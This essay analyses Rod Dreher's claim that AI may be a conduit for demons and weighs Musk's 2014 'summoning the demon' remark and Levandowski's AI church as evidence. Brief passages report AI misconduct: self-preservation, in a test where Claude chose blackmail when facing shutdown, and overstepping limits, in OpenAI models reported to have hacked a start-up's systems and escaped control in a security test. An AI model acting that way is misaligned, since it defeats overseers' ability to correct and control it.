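# Rod Dreher's use of technologists' religious language about AI: Musk's "summoning the demon" and Levandowski's AI church

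## What Dreher claims about AI and why he quotes technologists

Rod Dreher is an American conservative writer and an Orthodox Christian. His best-known book, *The Benedict Option* (2017), urged Christians to form communities that could carry their faith through what he sees as the breakdown of Western civilization. Since at least 2023, he has argued that artificial intelligence may be a channel for demons, by which he means real, personal, malevolent spirits. He supports this argument partly by quoting people who build or fund AI, and he treats their statements as evidence because of who they are.

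Some technologists have described AI in religious terms that a critic like Dreher can quote. Elon Musk said in 2014 that with AI "we are summoning the demon". Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who made a fortune in self-driving cars, founded a church to worship "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence", a godhead being a divine being or nature. Greg Epstein's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* quotes that phrase from the church's filing with the US tax authority. How much such words help Dreher depends on whether they should be read literally, as claims that spirits or gods are involved in AI, or figuratively, as comparisons about power, risk or control.

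### *Living in Wonder*

Dreher's claim about AI is part of a larger argument he made in *Living in Wonder* (2024). He told Daniel Oppenheimer in *American Demons* (2024) that modern people have lost "enchantment", the sense that God is real and present everywhere. Dreher calls this loss disenchantment, a term he takes from the sociologist Max Weber, and thinks it leaves people with a false picture of reality. Many of them still believe in God, but he told Lincoln Brown of PJ Media in December 2024 that theirs is "a god of concepts in our head".

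In *Rediscovering the Enchanted Universe*, a review of the book for Catholic World Report, the medievalist Sandra Miesel lists the culprits Dreher names, from the Scholastic philosophers and Descartes through the Reformation to capitalism and the Industrial Revolution. His remedy is prayer and attention to beauty. Christianity Today's 2024 review summarizes this as putting away the phone and reciting the Jesus Prayer, a short Orthodox prayer, preferably hundreds of times.

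Dreher also warns against false forms of enchantment, naming the occult, psychedelic drugs and technology. He thinks there is something real in them. He told Brown that people who take the drug DMT do meet spiritual beings, but that these beings are "not of God" and the drug leaves the soul "porous" to dark entities. On this view, a chatbot user who senses a presence on the other side of the screen may not be imagining it.

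Dreher also uses the existence of demons to argue for God. According to Steve West's chapter summary *Living in Wonder* (2026), which shares the book's title, the first chapter argues that demons try to drive people away from Jesus, but that their existence proves materialism false. On this reasoning, evidence of a demon is evidence that the spirit world is real. The book opens with a young lawyer whose strange encounters seemed at first to involve extraterrestrials but, by Dreher's account, turned out to be demonic. Dreher later argues in much the same way about technology.

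### Aliens, Ouija boards and a severed head

Dreher makes this claim in chapter 6, "Aliens and the Sacred Machine", outlined here from Miesel's summary rather than in his own wording. In her account, he holds that UFOs are diabolical delusions, not visitors from space, and builds on ideas that Jacques Vallée, a French astronomer and information specialist, published in 1989. Spirits posing as aliens, or as bodiless beings from another dimension, could use information technology to spread a religion of Antichrist, more easily if arrogant "techbros" summoned them in search of greater knowledge. Katelyn Beaty, in Religion News Service's *Rod Dreher's 'Living in Wonder' is a cry for mystery*, names the Orthodox priest Seraphim Rose as another source for Dreher's ideas.

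As Miesel reports it, the chapter makes a claim about what could happen. This claim puts technologists in an awkward position, as both possible witnesses to the demonic and the people most likely to let it in. Miesel mentions the book's reports that magic has become fashionable in Silicon Valley because it seems to work and promises control. Much of the rest of her account of Dreher on technology does not depend on demons. It covers damaged concentration, virtual experience replacing real experience, AI companions that outdo human ones, and the promise of electronic immortality.

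Other writers repeat images from Dreher's newsletter, most often the Ouija board. This is a board printed with letters, over which a pointer moves under the players' hands, supposedly spelling out messages from spirits. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Demonic?* (2025), published in a Scottish local newspaper, Stephen Steele quotes Dreher as saying that "a number of people involved in AI" believe it to be "a kind of high-tech Ouija board", which "higher intelligences" use to communicate with humans. Dreher attributes this belief to others but does not name them in the sentence.

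The phrase can lose that attribution when others repeat it. *Demons and ChatGPT*, a June 2025 essay in First Things, presents "high-tech Ouija boards" as Dreher's own description of how people treat chatbots. The essayist thinks it impossible to say, in any given case, whether demons are behind the machine. The phrase is therefore used to make two claims, one about what some engineers believe and another about how users behave.

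The Ouija board comparison suits Dreher because the board has no mind, and nobody who fears one thinks it does. On this view, a chatbot could be exactly the statistical text-predictor that sceptics describe and still carry messages from somewhere else. Showing how the machine works therefore does not settle the question for someone who already believes that spirits can act on matter.

Dreher also compares AI to the severed head in C. S. Lewis's novel *That Hideous Strength* (1945), as Andrew Brown (2025) recounts in the Church Times article *Are there really demons in the machine?* In the novel, a scientific institute keeps alive the head of a man named Alcasan. The technologists treat it as an oracle, but it is in fact "a portal of the demonic". Dreher added, "That's what I think AI might be, at least in part." He was responding to a June 2025 New York Times report on ChatGPT users who had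 slid into delusion, among them a man whom the chatbot told he could fly if he truly believed it, and a mother of two who thought she had discovered "interdimensional communication".

That sentence has two hedges. "Might" makes the whole claim a possibility, and "at least in part" allows that AI may be mostly something else, while leaving room for the demonic part to be larger than he is ready to say.

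The Lewis comparison also weakens Dreher's appeal to insiders. In his retelling, the scientific characters are wrong about what Alcasan's head is, so a reader shouldn't trust their account of it. If AI is like the head, its builders may also be wrong about what it is.

### Where Musk and Levandowski come in

The documented passages do not show Dreher quoting Musk or Levandowski, although Musk's demon and Levandowski's Godhead would both fit his case. Neither man appears in Miesel's account of chapter 6, in Beaty's review, or in the lines that Andrew Brown quotes from the newsletter. Steele places Musk's remark directly before Dreher's sentence about the Ouija board, but does not say that Dreher quotes Musk. None of these sources pairs Levandowski with Dreher in this way.

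None of these writers gives any wording, context or inference from Dreher for either example. He may still have used them, since the book runs to 288 pages and he publishes several newsletter columns a week, each several thousand words long. But anyone who writes that Dreher "cites Musk" to prove that AI is demonic would need to quote the passage.

Dreher does quote other technologists in *The Atlantic Profiles Your Working Boy*, a post from early 2026 that reproduces part of a New Yorker article about Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. Lindsey, a researcher there and a self-described sceptic about language models, says that their growing "self-awareness" has started to win him over. Lindsey also says he sees nothing "mystical" going on, and Dreher leaves that sentence in without comment. Dreher then quotes a passage in which the most candid researchers admit that they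 are building AI "because we can".

Dreher concludes from all this that nothing will stop AI, even if it is bad for us, a claim that does not involve demons. The same post includes a viral list of AI safety incidents, among them a test in which Claude, told that it faced shutdown, chose blackmail 84% of the time. Dreher says that Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company, has confirmed every item.

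### The argument in steps

In none of these passages does Dreher lay out his case as premises and a conclusion. Put in order, an argument from insider testimony would run as follows:

1. The people who build and fund AI know better than outsiders what it is. (Reconstructed.)
2. A number of them describe it in religious terms, or believe that higher intelligences communicate through it. (Dreher states the part about higher intelligences. The broader wording is a reconstruction.)
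3. They have no motive to help a Christian critic of technology. (Reconstructed.)
4. So outsiders should take their words seriously, and perhaps literally. (Reconstructed. Dreher does say, on his own account, that AI might be a demonic portal.)

Dreher's claim about insiders is stronger than Musk's or Levandowski's statements support. He says that some insiders, whom he leaves unnamed, believe AI is a channel to higher intelligences. Musk compared AI to stories about summoning, and Levandowski's filing concerned a Godhead that people would develop with hardware and software. On its face, neither statement is a claim that spirits already use the machine.

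The premise about motive has some support in how Dreher treats other witnesses. He told Oppenheimer that *Living in Wonder* includes two public figures who had overwhelming spiritual experiences and then rejected them, because accepting them would have meant changing their lives. He said such people tell the story "on themselves". A secular engineer who talks about gods and demons would appeal to him for the same reason, since the words seem to go against the speaker's interests.

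Dreher has grounds to distrust the premise about expertise. In the same interview, he recalled that "authorities I trusted" and his own conscience had convinced him to support the Iraq War, and that he later realized he had wanted revenge for the attacks of September 11.

Oppenheimer asked Dreher how he decides whose supernatural stories to believe. Dreher answered that people he knew had recommended most of his witnesses, that he had left out those whose accounts did not seem true, and that much of the judgement was intuition. "We are not talking here about science," he said. He added that when something that seems spiritual happens to him, he questions it first, because believing in a false experience is riskier than dismissing a true one. Applied to technologists' religious language, that rule would mean reading it figuratively until something forced a literal reading.

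### Kingsnorth's precedent

Paul Kingsnorth, an English novelist living in Ireland and, like Dreher, a convert to Orthodoxy, had already published a fuller version of the argument in 2023, first on his Substack and then, shortened, in The Free Press. He asks what force lies behind the internet and AI, and begins with a two-hour conversation between Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist, and a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney, which produced lines about wanting to be free and alive. Kingsnorth says the transcript reads like "some being struggling to be born". He writes that traditional cultures all had a name for a realm of the demonic and unseen, and suggests that these things may come from there.

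Under the heading "What if it's not a metaphor?", Dreher then quotes four people as evidence. The transhumanists Martine Rothblatt and Elise Bohan say, respectively, that by building AI systems "we are making God" and that "we are building God". The futurist Kevin Kelly sees "more of God in a cell phone than in a tree frog". Ray Kurzweil asks whether God exists and answers, "Not yet."

Kingsnorth relies just as heavily on a single verb. The journalist Ezra Klein had written that many AI developers feel a responsibility to "usher" a new form of intelligence into the world, and Kingsnorth asks who is being ushered in. The verb is Klein's own, from his summary of many conversations. When Kingsnorth returns to the passage, he changes Klein's "intelligence" to "a new consciousness" but keeps the quotation marks.

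Kingsnorth then discusses Rudolf Steiner, the Austrian occultist who predicted the incarnation of Ahriman, a spirit of cold calculation and matter, and a 1986 paper that proposed the computer as Ahriman's body. He says he doesn't accept Steiner's theology. But he argues openly from insider testimony, telling readers inclined to scoff that many designers of the digital future "have a theology centered around this precise notion", meaning that the machines are a body coming to life.

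The argument has a gap, because Rothblatt, Bohan and Kurzweil talk about making a god, while Kingsnorth asks where one is arriving from. Kurzweil's "Not yet" even implies that no god exists now to come through the machine.

Dreher plainly draws on Kingsnorth, but it is harder to establish whether he draws on this essay. Miesel notes that *Living in Wonder* uses Kingsnorth's idea of "The Machine", his name for the social forces that dissolve limits and identities, and profiles him as one of three makers of beauty. The two men also share the image of the internet as "a giant Ouija board", which Russell Moore uses to introduce Kingsnorth's more recent thinking in *Paul Kingsnorth on the Dark Powers Behind AI*. The essay came out more than a year before Dreher's book, so influence is likely. But neither Miesel nor any of the other writers on Dreher traces a passage of his to it, and none of them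 reports him using the quotations from Rothblatt, Bohan, Kelly and Kurzweil.

### How firmly Dreher holds the claim

This material mixes three conclusions. The weakest is that technologists treat AI as a god. A stronger one is that AI invites idolatry, which in Christian teaching means giving a made thing the worship owed to God. The strongest is that demons act through AI. A church like Levandowski's could be good evidence that some technologists revere AI without being evidence that demons act through it.

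Dreher was already writing about demons in 2023, when, according to RealClearReligion's *Is AI Demonic?* (2025), he looked into a YouTube video in which a father described his son's exchange with a chatbot. The boy asked whether it was a disembodied spirit, and it eventually replied that it was a nice demon whose father was Satan. *Is AI Demonic?* presents Dreher as arguing without qualification that chatbots are a "conduit" to real demons, though "conduit" is the outlet's word. The evidence in this case came from a child's exchange with a chatbot, and no technologist was involved.

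Dreher's 2024 statements are more cautious. By Miesel's account, he writes in the book that spirits "could" use information technology. When he spoke to Lincoln Brown that December, he called the occult demonic and said that psychedelics open people to dark entities, but he said only that technology was among the "false pathways". In The Symbolic World's November podcast *Rod Dreher*, the segment on AI lasted less than three minutes before the conversation turned to UFOs and "the great religious deception".

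Dreher's answer in 2025 was "might be, at least in part", and he gave a longer one in early 2026. Robert Worth (2026) wrote in *Rod Dreher's Demons*, a profile for The Atlantic, that Dreher often speaks of AI as a portal to the demonic. Dreher quoted the passage in his newsletter and replied, "All true". Worth also suggested that the demonic is partly a metaphor for Dreher. Dreher first thought Worth was wrong about this, since he "absolutely" believes in demons, but on a second reading he found the suggestion plausible. He wrote that AI "could be — could be — a vector for literal demons", and that even if it is not, people "will come to treat" it as a kind of god or demon.

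In that reply, Dreher says only that there could be demons in AI, using "could be" twice, but he predicts that people will idolize AI whether or not any demon is present. He says least in his own words about the most modest conclusion, that technologists in particular treat AI as a god. Kingsnorth argues that at length, whereas Dreher's prediction is about everyone.

In his interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, Dreher also seems to warn of idolatry rather than demons. Douthat's published description of the episode mentions the dangers ahead "when we grant godlike powers to our technology" and Dreher's fear of a "Weimar America", but not demons. However, the description is only a few sentences long, and the wording is Douthat's.

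## Musk's remark about summoning the demon

Musk made the remark on 24 October 2014 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where the department of aeronautics and astronautics was holding a symposium for its centenary. The department's head, Jaime Peraire, interviewed him on stage. SpacePolicyOnline.com's *Elon Musk Interviewed at MIT Centennial Celebration, October 2014* lists rockets, Mars exploration, Tesla cars and hyperloops among the subjects. Musk made the remark about AI a little over an hour into the video, in answer to a question from the audience.

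In the transcript that Klee published in *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'*, an audience member said AI might be the biggest "gamechanger" ever and asked whether Musk planned to enter the field and whether the technology was close to ready. Musk did not say whether he had plans. He said people should be very careful with AI and guessed that it was probably "our biggest existential threat", meaning a threat to humanity's survival. He said he was increasingly inclined to want regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international, "just to make sure that we don't do something very foolish".

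Musk then said, "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon." He reminded the audience of stories about "the guy with the pentagram, and the holy water", who is sure he can control the demon, and said this "doesn't work out."

The questioner joked that there would be no HAL 9000 going to Mars, referring to the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Musk replied that HAL would be easy, and was "like a puppy dog" next to the AI he had in mind. Silicon Republic takes "easy" to mean easy to handle. If so, this exchange was also about control. Musk seems to have been serious. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk*, he was so caught up in the subject that he had to ask the next questioner to repeat herself.

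### Differences between the transcripts

Published versions of Musk's answer differ slightly. Klee, Silicon Republic and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge quote him as saying "You know those stories" and "Doesn't work out". The Register's *UNCHAINING DEMONS which might DESTROY HUMANITY* and Kedmey's *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (2014) give "In all those stories" and "Didn't work out". The European Conservative's *Dying Monkeys, Design Machines* changes "the demon" to "a demon".

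One difference between the transcripts affects the meaning. The Register quotes Musk as saying "Increasingly scientists think" there should be regulation, which turns his own opinion into a report of what scientists believe. This is probably a mishearing, since Klee, Silicon Republic, CSER and Live Science all have him saying that he is increasingly inclined to think so. All the versions contain the word "stories".

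### The summoner's mistake

In the stories Musk had in mind, someone summons a demon to use its power. The summoner trusts a pentagram, a five-pointed star, to hold the demon in place and holy water to keep it away, but they fail. In Musk's comparison, the developer is the summoner, the AI is the demon, and the pentagram and holy water are whatever safeguards the developer relies on. Musk was warning that developers may be just as wrong to feel sure they can control AI.

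This is a weak argument, because fiction is poor evidence about engineering and a story like this is only interesting if the pentagram fails. But Musk had given a more technical reason about two weeks earlier, which Geier (2014) reported in *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*. He was worried about a machine "involved in recursive self-improvement", meaning one that repeatedly makes itself more capable, whose "utility function" was harmful to humanity. A utility function is a formal statement of what a system is trying to maximize. Unlike a demon, such a machine could be dangerous without being malicious.

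The Register compared Musk's summoner to Dr Faustus, who is ruined because he has to keep his side of a deal with the devil. Musk's summoner, however, makes no deal. He fails because he wrongly believes that his pentagram and holy water will let him control the demon.

### Bostrom's genie

In August 2014, Musk had recommended *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and tweeted that AI was "Potentially more dangerous than nukes". Chess reports in *A Demon in a Box?* that in 2016 Bostrom likened creating AI to "creating a genie", which is why he stresses getting one's commands right.

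In the usual genie story, the wisher gets exactly what he asked for and finds that it isn't what he wanted. The genie can obey perfectly because the mistake is in the wish. In Musk's story, the summoner fails to contain the demon. Musk's earlier worry about a harmful utility function is closer to the genie story. In both stories, someone overestimates his control over something more powerful than he is.

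Bostrom's genie illustrates this point without Christian theology, though the idea of a genie comes from the jinn, which Islamic tradition treats as real. Anyone who takes Musk's demon literally and Bostrom's genie figuratively therefore needs a reason to treat them differently. A Christian reader may already believe in demons and not in genies, but that belief doesn't come from Musk or Bostrom.

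AI researchers were making such comparisons long before either man. Chess describes a 1977 conference at which Marvin Minsky, Herbert Simon and two others began the history of AI with the mechanical helpers of the Greek god Hephaestus and the golem, the artificial man of Jewish legend. They joked that several scientists in the field traced their ancestry to the rabbi who made the Golem of Prague.

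### The remark as evidence for demons

Musk's remark counts as insider testimony for Dreher's conclusion only if Musk believes in demons and investing in AI put him in a position to recognize one. His answer at MIT gives no evidence of either.

Musk's comparison also gives AI a different role from the one Dreher gives it. Dreher compares AI to a Ouija board and a severed head, which are channels that a demon speaks through, while Musk compares AI to the demon itself. Musk's first sentence is ambiguous, because "with artificial intelligence" could mean "by means of artificial intelligence", which would make AI the tool of the summoning. But the rest of his answer suggests that he meant AI was the demon, since he had just named AI as the threat and went on to compare it with HAL, a computer that no spirit operates.

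The European Conservative quotes a line from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), "For thousands of years men dreamed of pacts with demons," and says that Musk used the same metaphor. The demon in the novel is also an artificial intelligence, one that wants to free itself and grow.

Quoting only the sentence about the demon leaves out much of the context: the word "stories", the overconfident man with the pentagram, HAL, and the call for regulation, which makes more sense as a response to a dangerous technology than to an evil spirit. An early article from the Oxford Martin School, *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*, omits the sentence on oversight that came between the existential threat and the demon, and says that Musk had described AI as a "demon". The headlines by Klee and Kedmey were more careful, using "compares" and "is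 like".

Dreher could still fairly use the remark as evidence that Musk was alarmed about AI and thought stories of summoning suited a power people might call up and fail to control. Musk was a leading investor speaking seriously about a danger in his own field. According to Live Science, he had already joined Ashton Kutcher and Mark Zuckerberg in a $40 million investment in Vicarious, a company trying to build an artificial brain, and said he wanted to "keep an eye on" the technology. He had also joined CSER's advisory board.

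### Does Musk believe in demons?

Musk has talked about religion in several interviews, but he does not say in any of the published accounts that he believes in demons or meant the 2014 phrase literally. In January 2024 he told the commentator Ben Shapiro that his religion was "one of curiosity" (Mollman, 2024, *Elon Musk says his religion is 'one of curiosity'*). He has also called himself "not very religious".

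Musk's more recent comments are friendlier to belief. On Katie Miller's podcast, he named God as the figure he most admires, according to Christianity Daily's *Elon Musk*. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Breaks Character With Shock Revelation About What He Truly Believes* reports that when Miller suggested he didn't believe in God, he answered that "this universe came from something" and that people have different labels for it.

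These comments make a literal reading of the demon remark a little less strange than if it had come from a firm atheist, since someone who believes in a creator may also believe in demons. But the comments are about how the universe began, and Musk made them years after the MIT symposium.

### What Musk did next

Musk soon entered the field he had warned about, co-founding OpenAI, which now makes ChatGPT. He left its board in 2018. Pastis (2023), in *Elon Musk once said 'with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.'*, traces his warnings through these years, most of them in plain terms. In 2017 he told a meeting of US governors that AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization", and he tweeted that it posed "Vastly more risk than North Korea". He later called for a pause in AI development. In July 2023 he announced his own AI company, xAI.

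By July 2026 Musk sounded resigned. "It just seems like all roads lead to acceleration of AI," he told The Economist, adding that one could be sad about it or "join the club". According to The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026), he recorded the interview the day before OpenAI disclosed that some of its most advanced models had hacked into a start-up's systems and escaped human control during a security test. Some observers noted that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and had a commercial interest in making its models look powerful.

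Even with that caution, the incident is a good example of what Musk's pentagram stands for, because people set limits on a system and the limits did not hold. An investigator would look for the cause in how OpenAI trained the models and set up the test. So the worry about control rests on ordinary evidence, and someone can share it without believing in spirits.

In August, Musk told staff at Cursor, which SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion, that AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control. He said this was why SpaceX's AI division had to build it before anyone else. In *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, which relies on a report by The Information, Landymore (2026) objects that it hardly matters who builds the technology first if nobody can control it. In Musk's earlier story, the man with the pentagram is sure he can control the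 demon, but Musk now expected to lose control of AI and wanted to build it anyway.

Less than three weeks later, Musk backed a slowdown. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Musk replied, "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Within nine hours, the four biggest AI labs had all endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

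The wording of Musk's 2014 answer is better evidence that he didn't mean the demon literally than the fact that he started an AI company. He started the company after saying that AI could end human civilization, so his willingness to build AI shows little about how dangerous, or how evil, he thinks it is.

### Bannon's version

People still use the phrase. TechRadar's *With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon* made Musk's remark a quote of the day in July 2026, including the pentagram and the holy water. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former adviser, used the phrase without them in an interview with Jon Stokes for Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*, saying, "We are summoning the demon in a very primal way."

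Bannon uses the phrase in a theological context, saying that the Holy Spirit makes humans in the image of God, "And now this is man doing it". He sounds much more literal than Musk, but the offence he describes is people taking over God's role. Stokes thinks Bannon's demon is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans across most kinds of thinking, which atheists such as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky also fear. On that interpretation, Bannon, like Musk, is calling the machine itself the demon.

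Rachel Bovard, a conservative writer on AI policy whom Stokes also interviewed, holds a view closer to Dreher's. She worries that chatbots may be portals for the demonic, and she thinks Silicon Valley's leaders can't see this because they are materialists. "You never understand the portals that you could be opening," she said of people with that outlook. If she is right, AI's builders are unreliable sources on what AI is, as Dreher's comparison with the severed head also implies.

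Stokes co-founded a company that builds AI writing tools, and he is a Christian who believes in supernatural evil. He doubts that superintelligence is coming, and the talk of summoning demons reminds him of boys around a campfire scaring each other with made-up ghost stories. But he says that users can reach parts of a language model that are "in a meaningful sense, demonic". By this he means disordered output, like the mutilated bodies that early image generators produced, and the darkness that models pick up from human writing.

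## Levandowski's church and its AI godhead

In September 2015, according to the design magazine Dezeen, Levandowski registered a nonprofit religious corporation in California called Way of the Future, with himself as chief executive and president. In its legal documents, its stated purpose was to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead" that would be an AI, and to improve society by understanding and worshipping it.

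He doesn't seem to have told the public. An essay from the University of Chicago Divinity School says he "quietly filed" the papers, and the church stayed out of the news until Wired found them in September 2017. By then Levandowski was well known because Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, was in a legal fight with Uber over trade secrets it accused him of taking. Uber had fired him that May. Gizmodo Australia notes that Wired's first article was largely a profile of his career. Other outlets singled out the church, including the Guardian, where Solon (2017) joked in *Deus ex machina* that he must be glad of a "religious fall-back project".

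Many accounts therefore date the church to 2017. *If Not a Religion, Then What?* (2025), a journal article on how states might treat AI religions, says that it became the first AI-based church registered under US law that year. The church did deal with the federal tax authority in 2017, which may have helped that date spread. But Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023) notes that Levandowski had incorporated it two years earlier, while he was working on self-driving cars for Google.

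On 31 October 2017, about a month after Wired's discovery, the church's accountant filed its tax return for 2015. Two weeks later, Wired published a long interview in which Levandowski explained his beliefs. Little more came out about the church until February 2021, when TechCrunch reported that he had closed it. According to the report, which drew on state and federal records and is quoted by Slashdot, Levandowski began closing the church in June 2020 and dissolved it at the end of that year.

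In November 2023 he told Bloomberg that he was restarting the church under the same name. Slashdot's *Anthony Levandowski Reboots Church of AI* quotes his claim that "a couple thousand people" were coming together to build a spiritual connection between humans and AI. He presented the church partly as a way to help ordinary people cope with the technology. "How does a person in rural America relate to this?" he asked. "What does this mean for their job?"

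It is unclear whether Way of the Future is active in 2026. Its last reported activity seems to be the 2023 announcement, and *If Not a Religion, Then What?*, published almost two years later, still refers to the church's "potential revival". Levandowski has meanwhile returned to a large engineering project. *Uber put $100m into Kalanick's Atoms, which hired Levandowski* (Popa, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that he is leading work on robotaxis at Atoms, a company run by Uber's former chief executive. Atoms denies planning to enter that market.

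### What the church taught

In the Wired interview, Levandowski said that what people will create with AI "will effectively be a god". Epstein quotes him as adding that it was "not a god in the sense that it makes lightning or causes hurricanes". If a thing is "a billion times smarter than the smartest human", Levandowski asked, "what else are you going to call it?"

Levandowski's "god" could be read as a superintelligence. He defines a god as anything above a certain level of intelligence, whatever it is made of and wherever it came from. By this definition no god exists yet, and whether one ever will is an engineering question. An atheist who expects superintelligence could accept all his predictions and object only to the word "god".

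Levandowski also described the god as having the internet for a nervous system, phones and sensors for sense organs, and data centres for a brain. In the Wired passage, which Phillips quotes in *Mechanical Theosis*, this god would "hear everything, see everything, and be everywhere at all times". Christians traditionally call God all-knowing and present everywhere, and Levandowski expects a machine to acquire something like both attributes through its equipment. His remark about lightning and hurricanes implies that he does not credit it with creating the world.

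Levandowski's god may also get its morals from its worshippers, the reverse of Christianity. He told Wired that he would love the machine to see humans as "its beloved elders that it respects and takes care of", and that he wanted it to conclude, "Humans should still have rights, even though I'm in charge." Big Think takes him to mean that people would program the machine to feel this way.

That seems to conflict with Levandowski's belief, reported in the same Wired passage that Phillips quotes, that prayer and worship were the only way to influence a deity. People who can program respect for humans into a machine already have another way to influence it. He may have meant that programming would work only until the machine took charge, after which people could only make requests.

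Levandowski expected AI to take charge. The church's website, as the Christian podcast Love's Last Call quotes it, described the aim as a "peaceful and respectful transition of who is in charge of the planet". Control would pass "from people to people + 'machines'", so humans would keep a share of it. Levandowski's view of the danger is close to that of Musk, whose summoner wrongly thinks he can control the demon, but his response is very different. He assumed that people would lose sole control of AI, and he wanted them to be on good terms with it when they did.

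The European Academy of Religion and Society's *The Way of the Future is now a thing of the past*, written after the closure, calls the church a "fear-induced religion". That description fits the handover and the plea for human rights, but it fits less well with the purpose in the California filing, to help bring the Godhead about, since someone who was only afraid of such a machine would have little reason to promote it.

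Levandowski planned a scripture called "The Manual". Patheos' *The Church of Artificial Intelligence Develops Its Theology* (2017) reports that he was still writing it at the time of the interview, two years after the church's incorporation. By then he had taken the title of Dean, which gave him the power to appoint the board of directors.

### Members, meetings and money

The original church left almost no trace of a congregation. The Verge reported when the church closed that it had never had a building or regular meetings. Brean (2017) wrote in *All Hail The Godbot* in November 2017, a few days before the Wired interview came out, that it had no worshippers or rituals. The "couple thousand people" Levandowski claimed in 2023 belong to the revived church. Religion Watch repeated his figure that December, but nobody seems to have counted them independently, and he did not say what someone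 had to do to be included.

The tax records are more exact. Siviq, a website that displays the returns of US nonprofits, has the church's 2015 return, which declared no charitable activities, income, spending or assets. It listed three unpaid officers. Levandowski supposedly worked five hours a week for the church and the other two worked three each, though it is unclear what they did in that time.

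The church had $175,172 by 2017, and TechCrunch found exactly the same sum in its later returns. A working church's balance would change as it took collections and paid for expenses such as rooms, printing or staff. The published figures do not show who gave the money or what it was for.

When Levandowski closed the church, he gave all of its money to the legal defence fund of the NAACP, the American civil rights organization. The Independent links the gift to the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd in 2020, and quotes him as saying that the fund was doing "really important work in criminal justice reform". The protests explain his choice of recipient better than his decision to close the church. He told TechCrunch that he had been thinking of closing it long before the donation, but he gave no clear reason.

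### Was it a stunt?

People doubted Levandowski's motives as soon as the church became public. Gizmodo Australia asked, "Is this guy for real?" Brean considered whether the church was a prank, a scam or a tax dodge, or whether the hope behind it was genuine.

The Waymo case made the doubts worse. Levandowski was accused of taking his employer's secrets, and he gave his long interview during the dispute, when he might have welcomed a stranger story about himself as a distraction. But the dispute can't explain why he founded the church in September 2015, when he still worked for Google and the dispute hadn't begun. The church also went unreported for two years, which would be unusual for a publicity stunt. The case could still have affected how much he said once Wired had found the filing.

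Money is not a convincing motive either. Epstein puts Levandowski's earnings from self-driving technology in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and $175,172 is very little by comparison. If he supplied the money himself, he may have saved some tax on it, but it eventually went to a charity.

Levandowski also kept to the idea when it could do him little good. Futurism's *Artificial Intelligence-Worshipping Church Officially Shuts Down* reports that he still supported the church's mission of developing AI responsibly after it closed. By then his legal troubles were over. A court had sentenced him to 18 months in prison for stealing trade secrets, and Donald Trump had pardoned him in January 2021, according to Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021). He started the church again in 2023, almost three years after the pardon. If he had invented the religion to get through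 a lawsuit, he would no longer have needed it, although a new wave of interest in AI did offer him a fresh audience.

Levandowski was probably sincere in thinking that a machine far more intelligent than people was coming and that "god" was a fair word for it. There is much less evidence that he worshipped it. The records for 2015 to 2020 contain no service, liturgy or prayer that anyone is known to have said, and nobody had built the machine he named as the object of worship. The original church looks more like a plan for a religion that its founder believed in but hardly worked on.

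### What the church adds to Dreher's case

Word on Fire, a Catholic outlet, says in its review of *Living in Wonder* that the book takes "deeper looks into the minds behind AI". If Levandowski's is one of those minds, his words are better evidence than Musk's that some technologists treat AI as a god. Musk was only comparing AI to something in stories, whereas Levandowski meant "worship" literally and set up a corporation to promote it. He used the words "Godhead" and "worship" in a legal document, repeated the idea in an interview two years later and came back to it in 2023.

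The church also closely fits the usual Christian definition of idolatry, since its purpose was to worship something people make. Few if any people in the industry have stated that intention more plainly, even if Levandowski did little to carry it out.

His words give much less support to the claim that demons act through AI. The church's filings with the tax authority, which TechNewsWorld's *The Rise of AI* quotes from Wired, describe the Godhead as "developed through computer hardware and software". Dreher's demons already exist and might use a machine to reach people, whereas Levandowski's god is a machine that does not exist yet and will, with luck, be kind. Even prayer needs no spirit world in his scheme, because the god would hear it through phones and sensors.

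Levandowski's 2023 phrase about a "spiritual connection" between humans and AI sounds closer to what Dreher fears, at least out of context. But Levandowski describes a connection with the AI itself and mentions no other being. To use the phrase as evidence of demons, Dreher would have to set aside the insider's account and argue that Levandowski is mistaken about what he is worshipping.

Solon's article also quotes Zoltan Istvan, a transhumanist who calls himself a "recovering Catholic" and who had no part in Levandowski's church. Istvan speculated that God, if it exists, has "already become pure organized intelligence", and that other complex intelligences may "already permeate our entire existence". His remark is much closer to Dreher's picture, since these minds would already be here and nobody would have built them.

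The church was small, which also makes it limited evidence about the industry. Phillips, a Christian writer, argues that a "techno-pagan quest for transcendence" drives much of Silicon Valley. Levandowski would be a useful example for that argument, yet Phillips calls him "clearly a fringe character" and moves on to better-known names. The University of Chicago essay describes Levandowski as one of thousands of AI specialists with grandiose visions of the future. Very few of them founded a church, however, and Levandowski's own colleagues are not known to have joined his in large numbers.

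The New Atlantis' *We Must Steward, Not Subjugate Nor Worship AI* suggests that a virtual church started by a Google engineer may be the closest anyone has come to worshipping AI. Epstein likewise treats Way of the Future as the most formal attempt at a community of AI believers. Both judgements make the church worth citing, but they also imply that a critic will have trouble finding a second example of the same kind.

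## Whether the technologists' words support Dreher's conclusion

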